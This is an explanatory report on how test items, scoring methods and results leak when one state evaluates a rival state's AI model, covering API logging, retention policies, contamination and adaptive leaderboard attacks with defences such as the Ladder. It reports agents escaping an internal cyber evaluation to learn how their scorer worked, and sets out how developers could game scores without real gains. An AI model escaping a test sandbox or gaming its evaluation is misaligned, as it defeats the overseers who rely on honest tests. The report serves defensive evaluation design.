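# Leakage of evaluation methods and test content when testing a rival state's AI model

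## What it means to test a rival state's model

Testing a rival state's AI model means giving questions and tasks to a system that another country's developers built, and judging from the answers what the system can do. A government might want to know whether a foreign model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or help a criminal break into a power company's network. But while the testers learn about the model, its developers may learn which questions the testers asked, how they mark the answers, what worries the testers' government, and sometimes what that government's intelligence services already know. This is a problem because a developer who has seen a test can train a model to do well on it, and because some of the questions are dangerous for anyone to have.

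As of late November 2026, no two rival states test each other's models under an agreement. Evidence about the problem comes instead from companies that let outside evaluators in, from governments that test foreign models on their own, and from arms control. Applying it to two hostile governments requires inference, because they have more reason and better means to cheat than most companies do.

### The parts of a test

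An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a reply. Its developer makes it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the replies are right. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret can instead sell access through an API, which lets outsiders send text to the model while it runs on the developer's machines.

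A test consists of items, a harness and a scorer. An item is one question or task, which could be a multiple-choice question on virology or an afternoon-long search for a software flaw. The harness is the software that gives items to the model, supplies its tools (such as a web browser) and collects its answers. The scorer is the rule or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The items can reveal what the testers are asking about, the harness can reveal what equipment they think a dangerous user would have, and the scorer can reveal the standard they set for success.

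A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, but the fingerprint does not directly show what the file contains. A tester can hand over the hash of its test items before a test and later show a referee that nobody has altered them since. A hash of a model's weights file can likewise identify which model somebody tested.

In this report, the "testing state" is the government that runs or commissions the test, and the "tested state" is the other government together with the model's developer. Treating that government and the developer as one party is a simplification, particularly for the US, where private companies build the leading models and know things about them that officials do not.

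### Three places to run it

Where the model runs largely settles who sees what.

If the developer has published the weights, the testing state can download them and run the test on its own computers, as US government evaluators already do with Chinese models. The items, harness and scorer never leave those computers, and the tested state need not know that a test took place. The testers can also examine the model's internals. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), a paper on how outsiders can evaluate privately held models, explains that this access allows stronger methods than reading the model's replies, such as an automated search for inputs that make it misbehave. The testers still cannot see the training data or tell whether the developer has a stronger model that it never published.

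This option is also lopsided. Chinese developers are pursuing wide adoption of open models, while most leading American models stay closed, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The US government can therefore examine many Chinese models without asking for access, while the Chinese government can examine far fewer American models this way.

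Testing a closed model usually means using the owner's API, which sends the test items to machines that the tested state controls, and the owner can record every one. The testing state can keep the scorer on its own machines, but it sees little beyond the replies and has to take the owner's word for which version of the model produced them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that owners have a motive to swap versions, since the model that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Some developers offer certain customers an agreement to keep no record of their queries and the replies, but it is unclear whether they use it for outside evaluations, or whether anyone could check that they had kept to it. An evaluator working with a friendly company may accept a promise, but between rivals it seems prudent to assume that the other side keeps everything it receives. A Chinese tester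 would also have trouble getting access in the first place, since Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict it in China.

The remaining possibility is a protected place that belongs to neither side. The tested state brings the weights, the testing state brings the test items and scorer, and only an agreed result comes out. A neutral organisation could run it, seeing all of both parties' material and confirming particular facts to each. Bucknall and colleagues think this would be politically difficult, because the owner gives up some control and everyone has to trust the intermediary. It is hard to think of an intermediary that Washington and Beijing would both accept. A hardware enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents its operator should be unable to read, might do part of the job instead. The early demonstration that the paper describes could run only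 standard benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, though not its weights.

### The mutual privacy problem

Most work on outside evaluation has focused on protecting the model owner's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator's secrets also need protecting, and they use some set notation to describe the problem.

M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator. I_M is everything M knows and I_E is everything E knows; the two may overlap. Each party's private set, P_M or P_E, is the part of its knowledge that it wants to keep from the other. At the outset, neither party knows any of the other's secrets, so P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ and P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. The evaluator's required set, R_E ⊆ I_M, is what it may demand from the owner, and the owner's required set, R_M ⊆ I_E, is what it may demand from the evaluator.

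A privacy problem exists when the evaluator requires something that the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), or when the owner requires something that the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual when both are true. The paper's symbols for the first case are correct, but its explanation in words swaps the two parties.

"Information" here includes facts, know-how, files such as models and datasets, and assurances, for instance that a secret has stayed secret. With a small extension, the notation also defines a leak as any event that puts a member of P_E into I_M or a member of P_M into I_E.

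Suppose state E wants to know whether an unpublished model from state M would help a person with modest training produce a dangerous pathogen.

E's testers want to measure the most the model can do, so they require a version without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about what a model knows. They want proof that they are testing the version M will use. They would also like to search the training data to help determine whether the model recalled a correct laboratory procedure from a textbook or reasoned it out. Reasoning is more alarming if no textbook covers the pathogen. M has grounds for refusing most of this. A model without safeguards is a hazard if it gets out, and the training data may hold commercial secrets or other people's personal information. P_M ∩ R_E therefore contains at least the unsafeguarded model and the data. Proof of the version is easier to provide, since an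 arbitrary label or a hash can identify a model without describing it.

In the other direction, P_E contains the test items, a few of which may describe steps that nobody should circulate, and the score at which E would call the model dangerous. It may also contain the reason the test focuses on one organism, which could trace back to a source inside a laboratory. M has no direct need for any of these. M needs assurance that E's people are staying within the agreed bounds, not copying the model or using it for weapons work of their own, and guarding whatever M has given them. But the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the test, and anyone who watches it sees the items, so P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty.

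The second overlap exists only because M has to read the test items to be sure of E's conduct. It would disappear if M could be sure without reading them. The first overlap is harder to remove, because E needs the unsafeguarded model itself, or at least the use of it for a few days.

Outside evaluators of companies' models now work under voluntary agreements and have little bargaining power, as Bucknall and colleagues note, because an owner who dislikes the terms can walk away. Testers may be in a stronger position when two states test each other's models. Each state would be M in one test and E in the next, so each would have something to withhold and would know that the terms it imposed as M would later apply to it as E. Nobody has tried this with AI models, so it remains a guess about incentives.

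When an evaluator keeps its test secret, outsiders cannot judge the test's quality, and the developer, which often knows best how to draw out what its model can do, is less able to help. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who reviewed an early audit of one of the company's models and concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues respond that evaluators could have deeper access instead, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knew, and that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators' competence. Deeper access carries over reasonably well to rival states, but accreditation would require a body that both governments trust, which poses the same difficulty as finding an intermediary. A testing state would also have to consider whether the developer's advice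 was steering it away from something.

### Where the US and China stand

The two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks that followed, attributes this mainly to the channel being run by generalist diplomats and White House officials who lacked technical capacity and had no authority over frontier models.

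Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an intergovernmental dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in remarks carried by TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington in September, they also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the announcement.

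Some people around Trump doubt that any Chinese promise on AI could be checked. David Sacks, one of his top AI advisers, said that month that China had "already rejected" slowing down its most advanced work. Unlike in Cold War dealings over nuclear weapons, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press reported. His objection seems strongest for a promise about the pace of development, because checking it would require knowing what goes on inside Chinese data centres. It is weaker for a promise about what a published model can do, since the US can download the model and test it. Unpublished models fall somewhere between, because the tested state chooses what to present.

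Researchers from both countries and elsewhere are working on the gap. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so Sacks may well be right about the tools that exist today.

Beijing publicly favours dialogue and opposes anything that looks like containment. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports both reactions, along with a call from Cui Tiankai, a former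 ambassador to Washington, to build up talks between the two capitals. None of these statements addresses inspection or whether China would let another state test an unpublished Chinese model.

The closest the dialogue has come to testing is a remark in a speech by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

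Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said that both men favoured safeguards on at least a minimal basis. When reporters asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent gave the most specific result a day later, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human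 control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. None of these accounts reports any exchange of testing practices, though officials may have begun one in private. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

Two states can exchange testing practices without testing each other's models. Their officials might compare how many attempts to allow a model at each test item, or when to remove its safeguards, and then continue testing their own countries' models. Neither side needs to share model weights or test items, and neither obtains a finding about the other's systems.

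It is also unclear who would do the testing if the two governments wanted to go further. Asia Society finds that neither has a body with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise of any US government body, but it works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no authority over what they release. China has no evaluator with clear authority either.

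Secrecy would hinder even a modest exchange of practices. An executive order of June 2026 set up a US process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Its central benchmark is classified, out of concern that published thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. Since the US government withholds those thresholds from its own public, it will presumably not share them with Chinese officials.

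## How test content and methods reach the tested side

The US government keeps its main cyber benchmark classified, but the benchmark's subject is publicly known. A test can give away one kind of information while the rest stays secret. The items can leak, as can the method (the harness, the scorer, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed per item), the results, and the testing state's priorities, which an outsider can often infer from its choice of topics.

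### One leak without the others

When testers send items through an API but keep the scorer and the pass mark to themselves, the tested side gets the items but not the method. Volkswagen's emissions cheating, by contrast, required only knowledge of the method. Bucknall and colleagues recount that some of its cars carried software that recognised the official US test from signs such as steering-wheel position and air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. They add that an AI developer would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

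Different people can also hold the method and the test items. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Working groups defined the hazards and the criteria for a violation. Data providers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the groups. A group member could therefore know what counts as a failure without having read any of the prompts. The trial also used a private test set from Singapore's AI safety institute. Its prompts remain secret, but the paper discloses that they try to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context, which reveals one of the institute's priorities but little else.

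An official who lets slip that a model failed leaks the result but not the test items or methods. Publishing a single score deliberately discloses the same kind of information, though a series of scores can also reveal something about the items.

A tester can hide only part of the method and still run a fair test. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, argues that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the instructions ask for software that reads two file formats and the scorer also requires a third, the model can fail despite following the instructions. The instructions must therefore state the requirements, and anyone who reads them learns what the requirements are. The pass mark and the number of attempts can stay secret, since neither is needed to do the task.

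A model can even contain a test's scoring rules. Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports this finding by Schaeffer and Räuker and repeats the experiment with the Pro version. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, but when researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

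Some of this could be good guessing, since choirs have conventional ranges. An automatic judge also did the counting. In the repeat, the older model listed hidden rules on 6 of 66 tasks too, compared with 34 for K3.1 Pro. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept applying the hidden rule, which is hard to explain as a guess. How the rules got into the model remains unclear.

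### Logs at the owner's API

Trask and colleagues stress that a test item sent through an API reaches the model's owner in plain text. Encryption in transit protects it only from eavesdroppers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in.

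Consumer chat pages have had looser terms, and researchers have been careless about the difference. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) examined 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. Ninety had used ChatGPT's web page, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. The reviewers estimated that researchers had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way. That total may be too high, because the reviewers generally assumed the whole dataset was sent when a paper gave no number. It also counts all the samples OpenAI could have trained on, whether or not it did. In several of the papers, researchers also sent the correct answers, either as worked examples or because they used ChatGPT for scoring.

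Many of these researchers used the web page because it was free, and others may not have known the terms. A government laboratory could make the same mistake. An analyst who tries out a draft test item on a rival's chat page leaks it before the test begins, and a team that asks the rival's model to mark answers may give the rival the answer key.

### Promises to keep nothing

Under a "zero data retention" agreement, a developer keeps no record of a customer's queries. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which the company keeps neither prompts nor replies once it has processed a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval first.

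The exceptions to zero retention matter more for testers than for most customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude batch processing, a natural way to send thousands of test questions, and OpenAI also excludes its own service for running evaluations. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if it thinks this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, whatever agreement the customer has signed. A test of hacking or pathogen-making consists largely of prompts that such classifiers are designed to flag, so the most sensitive items are probably the most likely to be stored.

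The owner also sets the terms and can change them. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it required that business customers' data be kept for 30 days. It dropped that rule less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Yet in late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed both models and their successors as requiring 30 days' retention unless the company expressly authorised otherwise. A tester would have to find out which terms apply at the time of the test.

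Even if the terms were perfect, an outsider could not tell whether the owner had kept to them. The model's replies are the same whether or not somebody copies the prompts, and the copying happens on machines that the customer cannot inspect. A tour of the data centre could not rule out copying, because a second copy could be anywhere. The testers could plant an invented fact in an item and check whether later models know it, but this would not catch an owner whose staff had read the item without training a model on it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography might one day prove that an API operator is not logging, but they knew of no existing work towards that.

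Zero retention probably protects a testing state against accidents and commercial misuse, but not against the rival government. Anthropic reserves the right to keep data where the law requires it, even under zero retention. When one state tests another's model, the tested state writes that law. A company could promise zero retention in good faith and then be ordered to store everything, perhaps with a ban on telling the customer.

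### People and publications

The people who write, check and run test items can also leak them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes insiders among the threats to remote evaluations and recommends non-disclosure agreements alongside technical safeguards. These agreements work when the people who sign them fear legal action, but they do much less when a foreign intelligence service pays or threatens a contractor. AILuminate keeps its prompts from most of its own working groups, which seems more useful here because fewer people are then able to leak them.

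Rival states may struggle to limit who knows the test content. Few people can write a hard item on virology or industrial control systems, and some of them may also write training material for AI developers. A developer that pays for a test may also get its contents by contract, as OpenAI did with much of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Publishing a test gives everyone access to it at once. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has been public since 2021. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an experiment that gave four Chinese base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) one problem at a time and let them keep writing after answering. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typing error from the original. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems and solutions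 in this way. Xiaomi's model reproduced 74%, DeepSeek's 9% and Tencent's 7%.

All four developers could have downloaded the same file, so the spread suggests that publication makes a leak possible and that the developer's filtering determines how much test content enters the training data. Low figures don't rule out a leak, because the probe only counts word-for-word reproduction and a model can benefit from items it cannot reproduce exactly.

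A paper can also leak the test method even when the test items stay secret. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) treats leakage of the test prompt, meaning the fixed wording and worked examples that surround each question, as separate from leakage of the test set. Testers publish such details because other scientists cannot judge a result without them. If a testing state publishes three sample items to show that its test is serious, the tested state also learns the format.

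### The tested model itself

A model with tools and network access may search for information about its own test. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

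OpenAI was testing its own models there, so the incident is not evidence that a developer would direct a model to spy on a foreign test. But a model reached through an API can leak test content without such direction, because whatever it reads on the testing state's machines goes to its owner as part of the conversation. If it opens a file that describes the scorer, the owner receives the contents of that file too. A model run from published weights on an isolated machine has no such connection to its developer, provided the isolation holds.

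### Fifty tasks through a rival's API

Suppose a testing state sends a cyber test of 50 tasks through a rival's API. In each task, the model tries to break into a small simulated network. It gets ten attempts per task, so the model's owner sees 500 runs. The harness and scorer stay on the testing state's machines, and the owner never trains on these runs.

The model's owner learns the tasks and their proportions from the prompts. If 15 of the 50 tasks involve one make of controller used in water treatment, the owner learns that somebody in the testing state's government worries about water supplies, and may wonder what that person has heard. The prompts also show how much help the testers give the model. A task that comes with a map of the network suggests that the testers have a well-prepared attacker in mind.

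Tool calls reveal details of the harness to the model's owner. When the model issues a command, the harness runs it and sends the output back through the API, so the owner collects a record of the simulated network, the software versions and the available tools. Many cyber tasks require the model to retrieve a hidden string as proof that it got into the target system. That string also appears in the record, so the owner can work out many of the results without access to the scorer.

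If testers send the same opening prompt ten times for each task, the tested side can see how many attempts each task gets. If the testers later run four of the tasks another 20 times, those are probably the ones whose results surprised them. Repetition also makes a test stand out from ordinary traffic. Anthropic said it had used the volume, structure and focus of prompts to distinguish three Chinese companies' attempts to copy its model's abilities from normal use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

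The timing of a test can suggest its purpose. A test that begins the day after a model's release looks routine, while one that begins a week after a cyberattack looks like an investigation. The pauses between messages show roughly how long the testing state's tools take to run, and perhaps whether a person is stepping in.

In an agreed test, the model's owner knows which account is the tester's. An unannounced tester might use false names, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests these may help little. The company used network addresses and other data about the requests to link over 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechInformed reported that Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. These are the company's own claims, and 500 runs would be much easier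 to hide than 16 million exchanges. An intelligence service would presumably also take more care.

Zero retention would cover only part of the data, even if the owner honoured it. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing. Anthropic stores a customer's specified output format for up to 24 hours after its last use, and the format's field names can show what the scorer looks for.

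The testing state could add decoy tasks on subjects it does not care about, but the test would then take longer and cost more. The decoys would make the state's priorities harder to infer but would not protect the 50 real items. The owner still does not know the pass mark, any items the testers held back, or the level at which they would call the model dangerous.

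## What scores alone give away

In the 50-task example, the model's owner learned the tasks by reading its logs. Testers can prevent that by running the model on hardware the owner cannot see into. But the owner usually still learns the model's scores. If it can submit one version after another, it can use each score to raise the next one without making the model more capable.

### Letting random answers vote

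Machine-learning competitions have long had this problem. On Kaggle, a site that hosts them, contestants submit answers to a test whose answer key is hidden and see their scores on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can climb such a leaderboard. A slightly stronger version of the attack works as follows.

Suppose a test of a model's safeguards has n = 500 requests, some of which the model should answer and the rest of which it should refuse. The developer submits k = 100 versions that answer or refuse at random, each in its own pattern. A random version typically gets 250 right, give or take 11. The developer takes every version that scored below half and reverses all its choices, which puts it above half. It then builds a final version that follows the majority of the 100 patterns on each request. The expected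 accuracy of this final version is roughly

Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. With these numbers, the square root is about 0.357 and Φ is about 0.64. The final version gets about 320 of the 500 requests right, although it cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. On new requests it would get half.

The approximation treats a random version's score as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The average distance from the mean of a bell curve is √(2/π) standard deviations, so after the reversals, each version is right on any one request with a probability of about 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), which is 51.8% here. If a right vote counts as +1 and a wrong vote as −1, each vote averages √(2/(πn)), with a standard deviation of almost 1. The sum of k votes then averages k√(2/(πn)), with a standard deviation of about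 √k. By the central limit theorem, this sum roughly follows a bell curve, so the chance that it is positive is about Φ(mean / standard deviation).

Blum and Hardt drop the low-scoring versions instead of reversing them. That leaves about half the votes and gives about 60% in this example. They prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

Only the ratio of versions to items matters, so ten versions do about as much damage to a 50-item test as 100 do to a 500-item test. Reaching 95% on 500 items this way would take about 2,100 versions, so a high pass mark gives some protection. But if the tester reports exact scores, someone who controls every answer can work out the whole answer key in 501 submissions by changing one answer at a time.

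Kaggle contestants can see the questions, but the voting attack could work even if nobody at the developer read a test item. Each version of a model could choose its answer by hashing the request's wording together with the version's number. The choices would look random, but the final version could recompute all 100 for any request and take the vote. This is an extrapolation from the mathematics, not a documented case. Rewording the items between tests would defeat the attack, because the hashes would change.

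A developer can also get some of the same effect without meaning to cheat. If it tries several training methods and keeps the one that scores best, it is selecting partly for luck on those test items.

A test's scores are harder to exploit when each item has more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) proves that the worst-case gain from reusing a test shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. In a cyber task where the model has to retrieve a hidden string, random guesses would nearly always fail, so the developer would learn almost nothing from their scores.

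The worst case also seems to be rare in ordinary competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning scores that rise on the test without a matching rise on new data. However, the final rankings in those competitions came from a separate test set that was used only once, so contestants had little to gain by attacking the public leaderboard. A state would have much more to gain if it could attack the test that decided the result.

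### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits which scores the tester reports:

1. The tester chooses a margin, such as two percentage points.
2. The tester scores each new version privately.
3. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than the margin, the tester rounds it to a multiple of the margin and reports it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the tester repeats the old best score, whatever the new version got.

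The voting attack works only if the developer knows whether each random version scored above or below half. Under the Ladder, a few lucky versions raise the best score early, and later versions rarely beat it, so the developer learns very little from those.

With high probability, the Ladder keeps the best reported score close to the true ability of the best version submitted so far, however the developer chooses its versions. The error is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. When the tester reports every score, the error can grow with √k, so extra submissions do much less damage under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can push the worst-case error below about √(log k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrows the gap between these two bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks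 as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

These guarantees are weak for tests of realistic size. With 500 items and 100 versions, the inequality in *The Ladder* allows an error of more than 40 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful. Reducing the error to five points would take hundreds of thousands of items.

The Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack on 4,000 items, using a variant of the Ladder that sets its own margin by a statistical test. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from picking the luckiest of k random versions. For 100 versions on a 500-item test, that error would be about six points. When they reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions, the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard.

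The Ladder's drawback is that the developer gets no score for a version that is worse, or only slightly better, than its best. This is tolerable in a competition, where only the best entry matters. But a testing state needs to know the score of the version that the tested state will use, which may not be the best one. Its testers would have to keep the true score secret and send the tested state only what the Ladder allows.

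The tested state could also get around the Ladder by submitting through several companies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds M accounts, the test needs roughly M times as many items for the same accuracy. The testing state should therefore apply a single Ladder to all the tested state's developers.

### Adding noise and a budget

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different defence, the reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set that it can read, and the tester holds a hidden set drawn from the same source. A program called Thresholdout stands between the developer and the hidden set:

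1. It scores each new version on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the practice score. The developer could have computed that score itself, so it learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

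The budget limits how often a practice score can be misleading. Until it runs out, every answer is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the submitted version's true ability. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, as long as few submissions draw on the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data. They generated 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. No program could truly predict the labels more than half the time. But when they used the hidden set to choose 500 promising attributes and then again to score the result, the reported accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points.

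That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. For answers within five points over 100 submissions, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one, the theorem requires more than five million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, but a testing state that used looser ones would be relying on experiments like theirs and not on the guarantee.

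The practice set is a bigger obstacle for rival states. It has to come from the same source as the hidden set, so in a test of pathogen-making it would give the tested state the kind of item the testers want to protect. This would matter less in a test of whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests. A hostile developer could also use up the budget on purpose and force the testers to write new items. The slides *(Not) Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* raise the possibility of adapting this line of work to tests of automatic threat recognition software, which is closer to a government's needs.

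### Twenty-seven versions from Meta

The best-known case of testing many versions and reporting selectively comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images, while Google had ten.

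To show how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving its model. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

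The paper's simulations are harder to use because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while another reports about 50 points from 20. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Some of any gain may have been real, since a company that tests 27 different versions and releases the best one probably releases a better model. But Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

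Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, as they disclose. Cohere complained to the organisers in November 2024 that its model was appearing in too few contests. The next month, the organisers published a policy promising that all models would appear at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say the differences continued.

Companies that tested more versions also received more of the test prompts through their APIs. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. If a state retests through a rival's API, each new version could give the owner another score and another chance to see the test items.

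### How much to tell a rival state

Testers who report a result for every item give away the most. On yes/no items, a developer that knows its model's answers can work out the whole answer key from one marked test. If the test ran through the developer's API, the developer also has the questions.

A single total is safer but still useful to the tested state. In the general design that Trask and colleagues propose, the enclave releases only aggregate figures and the two parties choose who receives them, yet the voting attack requires only a series of totals. But two governments would probably test a handful of versions a year, and five random versions would raise the score on a 500-item test only to about 53%. The attack is a bigger threat to an automated test that the tested state can run whenever it likes.

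Even a few total scores could reveal what a test is about. Suppose the tested state submits its unaltered model, a version with no training in virology, and another with no training in industrial control systems. If only the third scores lower than the unaltered model, the test is probably about industrial control. The state can infer this from three submissions without seeing any test items.

Reporting only pass or fail reveals much less than reporting scores, provided that testing stops at the first pass. Until then, every result is "fail", so the tested state could have chosen its whole series of versions before the first test. Retesting therefore only gives it more chances to pass by luck. If each unfit version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that any of 20 passes is at most 2%.

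Reporting totals quickly removes this protection. Dwork and colleagues show that if the earlier answers could have come out in N different ways, the chance of an undeserved pass can be up to N times higher. A total on 500 items can take 501 values, so one reported total raises the ceiling on that 1 in 1,000 chance to about 50%. After two, there is no useful ceiling. The real chance would usually be far lower, but the testers could not prove it.

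If testing continues after a pass, even pass-or-fail results can reveal individual answers. The tested state could take a passing version and spoil one answer at a time until it just fails. It could then change any other answer, and if the version passes again, the old answer was wrong. On a test for dangerous abilities, where a pass means scoring below a limit, the same method works in reverse.

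Allowing a retest after a failure seems reasonable, because the developer may have fixed the problem. But the developer designed the new version knowing that the old one had failed, and perhaps by how much, so a pass on the same items could mean either that the fix worked or that the new version happens to suit those items. Each further result makes the second explanation more plausible, and the testers cannot undo what the tested state has learned about those items. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that final evaluations use only items for which nobody has ever reported a score. A testing state could follow this by fixing the number of attempts in advance, retiring used items and keeping an untouched set for the last attempt.

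Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The limit would also work well for testing between rival states. Publishing every score conflicts with the Ladder, which works by withholding most of them, but the testing state could record all the scores and release them after it stops using the test items.

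## What a state can do with a test it has seen

A developer that has the test items can train its model on them directly, while one that sees only its scores has to work by trial and error. Training on the items can raise or lower the score, depending on what the developer wants, and it sometimes happens unintentionally.

### Accidents, high scores and low ones

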